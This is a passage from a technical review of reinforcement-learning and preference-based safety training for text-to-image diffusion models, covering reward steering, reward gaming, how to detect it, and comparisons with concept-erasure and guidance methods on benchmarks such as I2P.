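$$z'_c = \frac{z_c + \alpha v}{\lVert z_c + \alpha v\rVert}, \qquad r(x,c) = z_x \cdot z'_c$$

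The steering strength $\alpha$ is 0.5. The steered vector affects only the reward, and the generator still receives the original prompt. Multiplying out the reward shows what the steering does:

$$r(x,c) = \frac{z_x \cdot z_c + \alpha\, z_x \cdot v}{\lVert z_c + \alpha v\rVert}$$

The first term in the numerator measures how well the image matches the prompt, and the second measures how safe the image looks. The denominator is the same for every image in a group, so it has practically no effect on GRPO's advantages. The steered reward therefore combines prompt match and safety, much as T2I-SPO combines quality and safety.

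The table gives an invented example for the prompt "a naked woman in a forest", leaving out the denominator:

| Image | Prompt match | Safety | Ordinary reward | Steered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naked woman in a forest | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Dressed woman in a forest | 0.24 | +0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.27 |
| Empty beach | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 |

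With steering, the image of the dressed woman scores highest. The empty beach is the safest image, but it scores badly because it leaves out the rest of the prompt. Nobody has to make a picture of the dressed woman in advance, because the model only has to produce one by chance and have it score well.

The paper describes the steering in two incompatible ways. Its equation steers a prompt only if the prompt's vector points away from the safety direction, while its algorithm steers every prompt. If the code follows the algorithm, training also pushes images for harmless prompts towards "wholesome" content, which could affect a request for a picture of a funeral or a war memorial. If the code follows the equation, the method depends on recognizing unsafe prompts. All three unsafe phrases are about sex, so a prompt describing a stabbing might count as safe, and training would then reward a realistic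 wound. The main model avoided this problem because its only training prompts were harmless or about nudity, but a developer who adds violent prompts should check for it.

The researchers trained a rank-4 LoRA on all the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, about 2.4 million weights. These presumably include the cross-attention layers, which DUO leaves untrained. Each image took 50 denoising steps, and training used the last 40.

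They also trained a version with only the unsafe phrases. The table shows NudeNet's detections on I2P and the share of I2P images that Q16 flagged:

| Model | Breasts, genitals, buttocks | Feet, bellies, armpits | All detections | Flagged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 304 | 342 | 646 | 48.9% |
| Safe and unsafe phrases (main version) | 4 | 27 | 31 | 18.07% |
| Unsafe phrases only | 3 | 12 | 15 | 33.43% |

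The abstract reports 15 detections and an inappropriate rate of 18.07%, but these figures come from different versions of the model. The main version is better. It produced almost as little explicit nudity as the other version, whose lower total comes almost entirely from fewer detections of feet, bellies and armpits.

The main version reduced other harms unevenly. The share of images flagged by Q16 fell from 59.5% to 14.6% for shocking prompts, but only from 40.0% to 26.0% for illegal activity. A reward built around nudity may do little to reduce harms that don't involve bodies.

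The reduction in nudity carried over to other samplers, including deterministic ones. On 2,258 nudity prompts, NudeNet's average score was close to zero with all nine samplers tested. The model also scored higher than the original on following detailed prompts, but its FID was worse.

### Training a small controller instead of the generator

Reinforcement learning can also leave the generator unchanged. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with about 0.8 million weights that intervenes while the image is forming. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it acts at every fifth of 50 steps:

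1. A small probe estimates how unsafe the finished image would be.
2. The denoiser predicts the noise for the user's prompt, for no prompt, and for a text describing unsafe content.
3. A fixed rule finds where the prompt and the unsafe text push the image the same way, and takes the smaller of the two pushes as the unsafe direction $d_t$.
4. The controller chooses a strength $a_t$ between 0 and 1, and the system subtracts $3\,a_t d_t$ from the usual guided noise prediction.

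In the kitchen stabbing example, the prompt and the unsafe text should both push the image towards a wound, so the controller can suppress the wound. Only the prompt pushes the image towards blue tiles, so the tiles should stay.

The probe approximates a weighted average of the scores from NudeNet (40%) and OpenAI's moderation service (60%). Han and Lee trained it on 5,000 recorded generations so that the controller wouldn't have to run both detectors at every intervention.

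Because the probe can score unfinished images, the controller also receives a reward at each intervention. With the paper's settings, this reward is

$$r_t = w_t\,(s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}) - 0.001\,a_t^2 - 0.05\,\lVert x_t - x_t^{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards a fall in the unsafe score $s$. The others penalize strong interventions and distance from $x_t^{\text{base}}$, the noisy image that the unmodified generator would have produced. The penalty on strength never exceeds 0.001, so most of the restraint probably comes from the distance penalty. A further reward is based on the finished image's attractiveness, safety and match to the prompt.

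The weight $w_t$ rises from 0.1 to 1 during generation because early estimates of the final image are less reliable. The controller can therefore earn more reward by waiting. If the score rises by 0.5 early in generation, the controller loses 0.05, but it gains 0.5 by reversing the rise near the end.

Han and Lee trained the controller with PPO on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 harmless captions, and tested it on 647 other I2P prompts. Removing parts of the method from Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave these results, where IP counts images that score above 0.5 on the combined detectors:

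| Version | IP | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.19 | 15.76 |
| No reward at each intervention | 0.31 | 15.92 |
| No reward for the finished image | 0.22 | 18.43 |
| Subtracting the whole unsafe push | 0.23 | 17.84 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 0.22 | 16.12 |

The step-wise reward mattered most for safety. It helps the controller learn which of its interventions reduced the harm, which is hard to learn from a single final score. The final reward mainly preserved image quality.

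The full method had an IP of 0.21 in the main comparison, although its category figures average 0.19. The untreated model had an IP of 0.41, and SAFREE, a guidance method that needs no training, also had 0.21. Learning the strength of the intervention therefore brought little gain on ordinary prompts. When Han and Lee measured IP with Q16, which was not used in training, the controller reduced it from 0.43 to 0.20, compared with 0.23 for SAFREE. This makes it less likely that the controller had only learned to exploit the detectors used in training.

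The controller also slows generation. Intervening at every step took 4.35 seconds per image and gave an IP of 0.17. Intervening every fifth step cut the time to 2.05 seconds but raised IP to 0.21, and intervening every sixth step saved another third of a second but raised IP to 0.34. Each generator needs its own controller. Like other removable safeguards, the controller suits a company that runs its own service.

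### When online training is worth its cost

Training on fixed pairs usually takes less compute. Training AlignGuard's seven experts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 14 GPU-hours in total, and Ruan and colleagues trained T2I-SPO for about 6 hours on six GPUs, or 36 GPU-hours. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports "approximately 72 GPU hours on 8 GPUs", which could mean 72 GPU-hours in total or 72 hours on each GPU, for a total of 576 GPU-hours. The GPUs differ, and the figures exclude the work of making the pairs, which online training avoids.

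It is unclear whether the extra computation makes a model safer. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports that Q16 flagged 19.82% of AlignGuard's images on I2P, slightly more than the 18.07% for the new method. But the AlignGuard figure is lower than all five of the category figures it is based on, and two categories are missing. Poppi and colleagues measured an IP of only 11.4% for AlignGuard on the same benchmark, even though they counted images flagged by either Q16 or NudeNet. The nudity comparison, 31 detections against 425, uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 for AlignGuard and 1.4 for the new method. A fair test would train the same model with each method, using the same prompts and amount of computation.

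Until then, pairs are the better default. A person can check them before training, whereas online training uses thousands of scores that nobody reviews. Online training is most attractive when a scorer is reliable but a safe counterpart is hard to specify. For horror, Park and colleagues had to use "comfort" as the safe prompt, but a good scorer could recognize a less frightening image without anyone describing it. Harassment is a poor candidate for online training for now because detectors don't identify it reliably.

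A developer can also train on pairs first, then use reinforcement learning to reduce the remaining harm. Pair training would make safe images more common, so more of GRPO's groups would be useful for training. If it raised the share of safe images for a prompt from 10% to 50%, nearly every group of 16 would contain both safe and unsafe images.

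## Detecting when a model games its safety reward

Reward gaming means raising the score a model is trained on without achieving what the score was meant to measure. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give a formal definition for image generators. Let $\tilde R$ be the training reward and $R$ the quality the developer actually wants. The training reward is open to gaming if some model $\pi$ that maximizes $\tilde R$ does worse on $R$ than the original model:

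$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

where $J$ is the average reward over a model's images.

In safety training, $R$ has two parts. The image must contain no harm, and it must still show the harmless part of the request. If the prompt asks for a stabbing in a kitchen with blue tiles, a picture of two men cooking in that kitchen satisfies both parts. A violence classifier would also accept a gray square, a smear of color, an empty beach, or a stabbing in a style it fails to recognize.

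Two other failures can produce scores similar to those from gaming. In over-suppression, the model removes the harm but also loses harmless content, such as chefs holding knives. In narrow training, it stops drawing the harm it was trained on but still draws others. Gaming requires a different reward, over-suppression requires a milder one, and narrow training requires training on a wider range of harms.

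### What went wrong in SafeDiffusion-R1's ablations

*SafeDiffusion-R1* compares its steering reward, which combines prompt match and safety, with simpler rewards. The unsafe score is NudeNet's average on nudity prompts.

| Reward | Unsafe score | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| Penalty for matching nudity prompts | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
| Same penalty, plus reward for matching harmless prompts | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
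| Both, plus a penalty from the vision-language model LLaVA | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| Steering reward | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The penalty on its own led to clear gaming. It multiplies the match between image and prompt by −1, so an image earns more by resembling the prompt less. The earlier invented example of "a naked woman in a forest", with a gray blur added, shows the problem:

| Image | Prompt match | Penalty-only reward | Steered reward |
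|---|---|---|---|
| Naked woman in a forest | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| Dressed woman in a forest | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Empty beach | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gray blur | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The blur gets the highest penalty-only reward and the lowest steered reward. The real model trained with the penalty-only reward also produced blurred, structureless images that matched no prompt, safe or unsafe. Its training set had about 1,500 nudity prompts and no harmless ones, so nothing rewarded a recognizable picture. The model trained with the steered reward had an even lower unsafe score.

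The LLaVA penalty caused a milder problem, in which the trained model sometimes produced distorted images. The penalty subtracted a fixed amount, such as 5, from the reward whenever LLaVA classified an image as matching a description of nudity, and its size may partly explain the distortion. If one image in a group of 16 scores −5 and the others score about 0.25, the group's standard deviation is about 1.3. GRPO divides by this number, so a difference of 0.06 between two acceptable images amounts to only about 0.05 standard deviations, and the model learns almost nothing about which is better.

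Another experiment replaced the five safe phrases, or anchors, that help define the safety direction in the main version. With a longer list written by ChatGPT, the model scored only 10.8% on GenEval, which checks whether images show the right objects, colors, numbers and positions. The untreated model scored 42.1%. This looks like over-suppression, because GenEval's prompts are harmless. The longer list in the supplement includes "a cute animal photo" and "a delicious food photograph", so the reward may have favored generic pleasant pictures over images that matched the prompt. If the model drew much the same pleasant scene for every prompt, the failure would also count as gaming, but only the images could show whether it did.

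The version with only unsafe anchors is a case of narrow training, because those anchors described only sexual content. It had the fewest nudity detections of all, at 15, but Q16 still flagged a third of its I2P images. Image quality held up, with a CLIPScore of 0.312, compared with 0.313 for the untreated model, and an FID slightly better than the main version's. The protection carried over unevenly to other harms. Q16's rate for shocking content fell from 59.5% to 26.2%, and its rates for hate, violence and self-harm fell by roughly a quarter to a third, but its rates for harassment and illegal activity did not fall.

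### A safety reward that slowly erodes prompt following

Gaming can also develop too gradually for anyone to notice in a few sample images. Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a reward from a classifier of pornographic images. They warn that such a reward alone may lead to arbitrary content, because the classifier recognizes only a few things. Their remedy is an alignment reward with two parts:

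1. A captioning model describes the generated image, a filter deletes words such as "nude", and CLIP measures how well the image matches the cleaned caption.
2. CLIP also measures how well the image matches a fixed phrase, "a photo of person wearing cloth".

They then trained with each reward separately. The table shows the share of images from I2P's sexual prompts in which NudeNet found no nudity, and CLIPScore on harmless captions:

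| Epoch | Safety reward only: clean images | CLIPScore | Alignment reward only: clean images | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.8% | 31.05 | 91.9% | 31.15 |
| 30 | 95.7% | 30.26 | 93.6% | 31.02 |
| 50 | 96.1% | 29.84 | 93.9% | 31.01 |

Between epochs 30 and 50 of the safety-only run, the safety reward barely improved safety further, but CLIPScore kept falling. Someone watching only the nudity figures would have had no reason to stop training. The paper prints a CLIPScore of 21.16 for epoch 40, which is probably a misprint for 30.16.

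With both rewards, 98.0% of images were clean after 60 epochs, and CLIPScore was 30.79. The best weighting is uncertain. Doubling the weight of the safety reward unexpectedly lowered the share of clean images to 82.0%, which may reflect variation between runs.

The alignment reward also has a gap, because its first part compares the image with a caption generated from that image, not with the user's prompt. A clear picture of a dog would match its caption well even if the user had asked for something else. The fixed phrase keeps a clothed person in the picture, but neither part would keep the forest or the blue tiles.

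### What studies of quality rewards found

Most research on reward gaming in image generation concerns rewards for attractive images or for following the prompt. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token instead of by diffusion. They tested four rewards: HPS, which predicts human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model that checks the image against the prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO.

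HPS led to vivid, oversaturated images. The object detector and ORM led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects. All four rewards left structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. In a test on 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had such flaws and one without, eight existing reward models scored the one without higher only 39% to 68% of the time, counting a tie as half right. Grounding DINO and ORM each gave both images the same score in most pairs.

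The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as an extra reward. The question was refined automatically with about 200 labeled images. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58 on the smaller Janus-Pro model, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

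Not all of these results meet the formal definition of gaming. On the smaller model, training with HPS alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, despite the images' flaws. On the larger model, the same training lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, which is a clearer case of gaming.

#### Whether a KL penalty prevents gaming

The usual defense is a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that the penalty mostly delays gaming. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images showed similar flaws. Comparing runs after the same number of training steps can therefore make the penalty look more protective than it is.

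In theory, the penalty also changes where training ends. He et al. point out that if one image's reward is higher than another's by $\Delta$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose the original model makes one broken image for every 1,000 good ones, and the reward mistakenly scores broken images 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.02$, the trained model makes about one broken image for every seven good ones. With $\beta = 0.01$, it makes about 22 broken images for every good one. A strong enough penalty limits gaming but also limits what the model can learn.

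*GARDO* applies the penalty selectively. It ranks the images in a batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, then penalizes only the roughly 10% that the training reward ranks much higher than the others do. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to render legible text:

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy | HPSv3 (predicted preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 | 9.70 |
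| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| *GARDO* | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 |
| *GARDO* | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 |

*GARDO* did far less damage than training without a penalty while reaching nearly the same text accuracy, so its benefit did not come only from slowing the model's learning. Part of the benefit came from an extra reward for variety; without that reward, the HPSv3 score was 9.22. The slight decline by step 1,400 suggests that long runs still need monitoring.

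The original model is unsafe on harmful prompts, so a strong penalty there preserves the behavior that safety training should remove. These experiments don't address this problem. A developer could use a strong penalty on harmless prompts and a weak one on harmful prompts.

#### Whether several rewards work better than one

Rewards have different flaws, so an image that exploits a flaw in one may score badly on another. When Liang and colleagues trained only on GenEval, the model drew the requested objects but often left out the background. Adding HPS restored richer scenes and delayed gaming but did not prevent it, so they still recommend stopping early. Combining rewards also slows progress on each one. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the GenEval score reached 0.976 when the model was trained on GenEval alone and 0.924 when HPS and CLIP were added.

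For safety, Han and Li found direct evidence that adding a reward for image quality or prompt match limits the damage. Han and Lee found the same with their controller, whose CLIPScore fell from 0.31 to 0.27 without the reward for the finished image. The evidence for the delaying effect of KL penalties, the benefit of ArtifactReward and *GARDO*'s selective penalty comes from experiments on quality rewards. These results seem likely to carry over to safety rewards, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

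### Training and testing on the same detector

If the same detector supplies the reward and the test result, the test can't reveal the detector's mistakes. Suppose an untreated model makes 100 nude images per 1,000, and the detector misses 12 of them. Training against this detector cuts the number it flags from 88 to zero. The measured reduction is then 100%, but the true reduction depends on how many nude images the detector still misses. If training leaves the missed kind of image alone, 12 nude images remain and the true reduction is 88%. If the model also learns to replace 60 of the detectable images with nudity that the detector misses, 72 remain and the true reduction is only 28%.

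*ShieldDiff* has this problem because it used NudeNet both to compute its reward and to measure its main result. Han and Li avoided the problem by training with a different classifier and testing with NudeNet. Han and Lee repeated their test with Q16 to rule out what they call "circularity".

A detector may share the reward's weaknesses if both are built on similar models. *SafeDiffusion-R1*'s reward and Q16, for example, both rely on versions of CLIP. NudeNet is therefore a more independent test of *SafeDiffusion-R1* than Q16 is, although it detects only nudity.

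One held-out detector is rarely enough, because detectors disagree widely. In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), NudeNet flagged 51% of the images from one set of adversarial prompts, Q16 flagged 12%, and Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged 1.5%.

The scorer can also become less accurate as the model changes. Han and Lee tested the small probe that guides their controller on images produced under the trained controller, and the share of unsafe images it missed rose from 4% to 6%. The small increase is reassuring, but they measured it against the two detectors that the probe imitates, so the test can't reveal harm that those detectors miss.

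### A procedure for catching gaming

A developer can combine these checks as follows:

1. **Divide up the detectors before training.** Use one for the reward, at least one other for checks during training, and keep another for the final test. Choose detectors built on different encoders where possible, and measure their errors on a few hundred images labeled by people.
2. **Put harmless prompts in every batch.** Reward the model for following them. The right proportion needs testing. With 1,900 nudity prompts and the plain CLIP reward in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, the unsafe score was 0.700 with 2,000 harmless prompts, 0.246 with 7,000 and 0.816 with 100,000.
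3. **Generate a fixed set of test images at regular intervals.** Use harmful and harmless prompts that are not in the training data, with the same starting noise each time. For harmful prompts, measure how well the image matches a safe rewrite, since a safe image should match the original prompt less well. The harmless prompts should also differ in style from the training prompts. *SafeDiffusion-R1* improved on GenEval partly because it trained on similar prompts. Its score was 47.8% with them and 44.1% with nudity prompts alone.
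4. **Ask a vision-language model concrete questions.** For the kitchen, these could be whether the picture is clear, whether it shows two men, and whether anyone is wounded. If the model's answers also form part of the reward, use a different model for this check.
5. **Count the images that pass every check.** Averages can hide failures. If 90% of images are safe, 90% are clear and 85% show the harmless part of the request, as few as 65% may do all three. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, propose a similar measure for quality rewards, the share of images that beat the original model's on every reward at once. They also count the share that do worse on every reward.
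6. **Have people look at samples.** These should include random images, the images with the highest rewards, and those on which the training reward and the held-out detectors disagree most. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists artifacts and oversaturated colors as typical signs of gaming late in training. The random sample needs to be large enough to reveal rare failures. If none of 300 random images shows hidden harm, the true rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence.
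7. **Set a stopping rule in advance.** For example, stop if the training reward rises at two checks in a row while the share of images that pass every check falls, then return to the best earlier checkpoint. If safety has levelled off and prompt following is still declining, as in Han and Li's safety-only run, stop as well.

Ba and colleagues automate the last step for quality rewards. They prompt GPT-4o with examples of the early signs of collapse for each reward model. When GPT-4o detects those signs during training, the system removes the reward responsible and returns to a stable checkpoint. They found that a model rarely recovers once the collapse is obvious, so acting early matters.

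Choosing a checkpoint by a detector's score tunes the model to that detector, even if the detector never supplied a reward. The final test should therefore use the detector set aside at the start, new prompts, and images that were not used to decide when to stop training.

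## Checking how much harmful content is removed, against erasure and guidance

A developer who doesn't want to build preference pairs can use concept erasure or inference-time guidance, which take less work. Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that it can no longer draw a named concept. Inference-time guidance steers each image away from harmful content while the model generates it. Both can work from a list of words, without any images, so preference training justifies its extra work only if it removes more harmful content than they do.

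### How erasure and guidance work

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains a model to steer away from a concept permanently. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives its loss for an unwanted concept $c$ as

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \big(\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)]\big)\big\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's prediction and $\eta$ sets the strength. As an invented example, take a single number in the noise prediction. If the original model predicts 0.30 without a prompt and 0.50 for "nudity", the word adds 0.20. With $\eta = 1$, the training target is $0.30 - 0.20 = 0.10$, so the word now pushes the image away from nudity. One version, ESD-x, trains only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts tied to particular words, such as an artist's name. ESD-u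 trains the other layers and suits concepts that should disappear whatever the prompt, such as nudity.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new weights directly instead of training them. In each cross-attention layer, two matrices (the key and value matrices) transform the prompt's vectors before the image uses them. UCE replaces each old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimizes

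$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j\rVert^2$$

as *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) sets out. Here $E$ contains the concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ is the replacement for each, and $P$ contains the concepts to preserve. The first sum makes "naked" act like "dressed", for example, and the second keeps words such as "forest" working as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

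$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

An older method, TIME, protects every direction in the vector space equally. According to *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), choosing which concepts to protect lets UCE edit several concepts with less interference.

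After a single edit, other vectors can still produce the concept. RECE, from *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), derives such vectors, erases them too, and repeats the process. An extra term limits the damage to unrelated concepts. The whole procedure takes about three seconds.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) is the guidance method of Schramowski and colleagues. At each step, the denoiser makes three predictions: one without a prompt, one for the user's prompt $c$, and one for a fixed text $S$ that lists harms such as violence, nudity and theft. SLD combines them as

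$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \mu\,(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, S) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t))\big]$$

SLD sets $\mu$ separately for each number in the prediction. $\mu$ is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the harm text's by at least a threshold, and elsewhere it grows with the distance between the two predictions, up to 1. The published formula takes a maximum where the description implies a minimum. SLD can also wait a few steps before intervening, to preserve the image's composition. It can also strengthen corrections that keep pointing in the same direction.

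Schramowski and colleagues tested guidance at four strengths on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The untreated model's IP on I2P was 39%, and guidance lowered it to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% as the strength increased. In their examples, the medium setting added a bikini to a naked person, and the two strongest settings added more clothing, such as a dress.

### AlignGuard's comparison

Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard with SLD at medium strength, ESD-u and UCE. The table gives IP on the CoProV2 test prompts, which resemble AlignGuard's training data, and on two sets written mostly by people:

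| Model | Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| SD 1.5 | SLD | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| SD 1.5 | ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| SD 1.5 | UCE | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| SD 1.5 | AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| SD 2.1 | None | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| SD 2.1 | AlignGuard | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| SDXL | None | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| SDXL | AlignGuard | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

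Given 1,000 I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 would produce about 110 flagged images with AlignGuard, 190 with SLD and 250 with ESD-u. AlignGuard worked about as well on the other two models.

However, AlignGuard received more information than the other methods. It trained on thousands of image pairs covering 723 concepts, while the others received only the seven category names, such as "hate". When Liu and colleagues gave the other methods all 723 concepts, ESD-u and UCE collapsed. UCE's IP on CoProV2 fell to 0.02, but its CLIPScore on harmless captions dropped from 33.52 to 3.06, so its images were unrelated to their prompts. ESD-u's CLIPScore fell to 19.01. SLD remained stable but did not benefit from the longer list.

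The size of the prompt vectors may explain UCE's collapse. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each vector has 768 numbers. Erasing 723 concepts could determine what the matrix does in up to 723 independent directions, leaving as few as 45 for everything else. A later method, MACE, trains a LoRA for each concept, then merges the LoRAs, and can erase up to 100 concepts at once, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

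The comparison shows that AlignGuard can learn from a long list of harms on which ESD-u and UCE fail, but not that it would beat a well-prepared erasure method. Liu and colleagues tested erasure with either seven broad names or 723 concepts, and nothing in between. SLD could also have done better at a higher strength, since its strongest setting reached an IP of 9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, close to AlignGuard's 11% on version 1.5.

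### Why narrow and broad harms favor different methods

Ruan and colleagues, who developed T2I-SPO, tested the same methods again on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and added RECE. They used the sexual prompts in I2P, sexual prompts from a larger collection called NSFW-56k, and all seven I2P categories together:

| Method | I2P, sexual | NSFW-56k, sexual | I2P, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.90% | 57.05% | 35.49% |
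| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 9.99% | 17.50% | – |
| SLD (strong) | 11.92% | 36.35% | 18.83% |
| ESD-u | 5.05% | 14.05% | 21.31% |
| UCE | 5.80% | 14.65% | 24.15% |
| RECE | 4.70% | 13.70% | 23.52% |
| AlignGuard | 10.53% | 19.80% | 13.18% |
| T2I-SPO | 4.40% | 13.65% | 17.07% |

On I2P's sexual prompts, RECE left fewer than half as many flagged images as AlignGuard, but AlignGuard did much better across all seven categories. T2I-SPO had the lowest rate of flagged images on sexual prompts, though its lead over RECE on I2P was about three images out of 931.

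Erasure suits nudity because a fairly small set of words refers to it, so redirecting those words covers many of the prompts, but harassment has no such set of words. Narrow erasure can also do little to reduce other harms. When Liu and colleagues tested a published version of ESD-u trained to remove nudity, its IP on CoProV2 was 0.48, barely below the untreated model's 0.51.

Preference pairs can show a harm that no single word captures, which helps with broad categories. But AlignGuard has to fit all seven categories into one small LoRA, which may leave it with less capacity for removing nudity than a method that targets nudity alone.

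Across all categories, T2I-SPO had more flagged images than AlignGuard but a lower average safety cost (−7.73 against −6.14), which Ruan and colleagues interpret as less severe harm. The model that computes the safety cost also helped label T2I-SPO's training pairs, so the cost is not an independent test.

Ruan and colleagues may also have used a different rule for I2P's sexual prompts, possibly NudeNet alone. RECE's rate on those prompts is 4.70%, lower than the 6% that Liu and colleagues measured on harmless COCO captions with Q16 and NudeNet. A different rule would make the columns of Ruan and colleagues' table difficult to compare with each other.

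#### Which body parts remain

Ruan and colleagues also counted NudeNet's detections of six body parts. The table separates the explicit ones (breasts, genitals and buttocks) from the total, which also includes feet, bellies and armpits:

| Method | I2P, explicit | I2P, total | NSFW-56k, explicit | NSFW-56k, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 485 | 992 | 1,993 |
| Safety filter | 145 | 244 | 184 | 524 |
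| SLD (strong) | 61 | 160 | 358 | 1,029 |
| ESD-u | 16 | 62 | 47 | 313 |
| UCE | 17 | 75 | 65 | 345 |
| RECE | 7 | 47 | 73 | 336 |
| AlignGuard | 30 | 137 | 37 | 470 |
| T2I-SPO | 4 | 43 | 68 | 303 |

On NSFW-56k, AlignGuard has more total detections than the erasure methods or T2I-SPO, but the fewest explicit ones. More than 90% of its detections are feet, bellies and armpits, so the totals exaggerate its weakness on these prompts. On I2P, it has more total detections and more explicit ones than the erasure methods and T2I-SPO.

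The filter's I2P figures are probably wrong. Five of its six body-part counts are identical to SLD's, which looks like a copying error. Its NSFW-56k figures, which show a 74% reduction, are more credible. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same filter reduced detections by 73% on NSFW-56k and by 75% on I2P's sexual prompts.

The filter scored slightly better than AlignGuard on IP for both sets of sexual prompts. Preventing nudity is therefore, by itself, a weak reason for a company that runs its own service to train with AlignGuard, although the filter has the drawback of blocking the whole image.

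### Why figures from different papers can't be ranked

The ranking of the methods can change from one paper to the next. In Ruan and colleagues' counts for I2P's sexual prompts, ESD-u removed 87% of detections and SLD at its strong setting removed 67%. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, ESD removed 64% and SLD removed 71%. The SLD figures are close, so the papers differ mainly on ESD. This may be because the teams used different versions of ESD or trained it differently.

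The next table shows how much the conditions vary. All the figures come from I2P prompts or a subset of them:

| Method | Measured by | Model | Detector | Prompts | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, strong | Schramowski and colleagues | SD 1.4 | Q16 and NudeNet | All I2P | 39% | 13% |
| SLD, strong | Ruan and colleagues | SD 1.5 | Probably Q16 and NudeNet | All I2P | 35% | 19% |
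| UCE | Liu and colleagues | SD 1.5 | Q16 and NudeNet | All I2P | 36% | 30% |
| UCE | Ruan and colleagues | SD 1.5 | Probably Q16 and NudeNet | All I2P | 35% | 24% |
| UCE | Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024) | SD 1.5 | Q16 | 331 hardest, safest of ten images | 43% | 80% |
| UCE | Peng and colleagues | SD 1.5 | Four vision-language models | 331 hardest, safest of ten images | 31% | 25% |
| AlignGuard | Liu and colleagues | SD 1.5 | Q16 and NudeNet | All I2P | 36% | 11% |
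| AlignGuard | Ruan and colleagues | SD 1.5 | Probably Q16 and NudeNet | All I2P | 35% | 13% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | Its own paper | SD 1.4 | Q16 | All I2P | 49% | 18% |

Without treatment, the share of images flagged as harmful on the full I2P set runs from 35% to 49%. Different models don't explain the whole range, because the 39% and 49% figures are both for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 49% counts only images that Q16 flagged, while the 39% counts images that either Q16 or NudeNet flagged. Adding a detector can't lower the rate, so something else must differ, such as Q16's settings or how the teams generated the images.

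SafeDiffusion-R1 and AlignGuard each reduce harmful content by about 63% from their own starting points. SafeDiffusion-R1 ends at 18% and AlignGuard at 13%, as measured by Ruan and colleagues, because their starting points differ.

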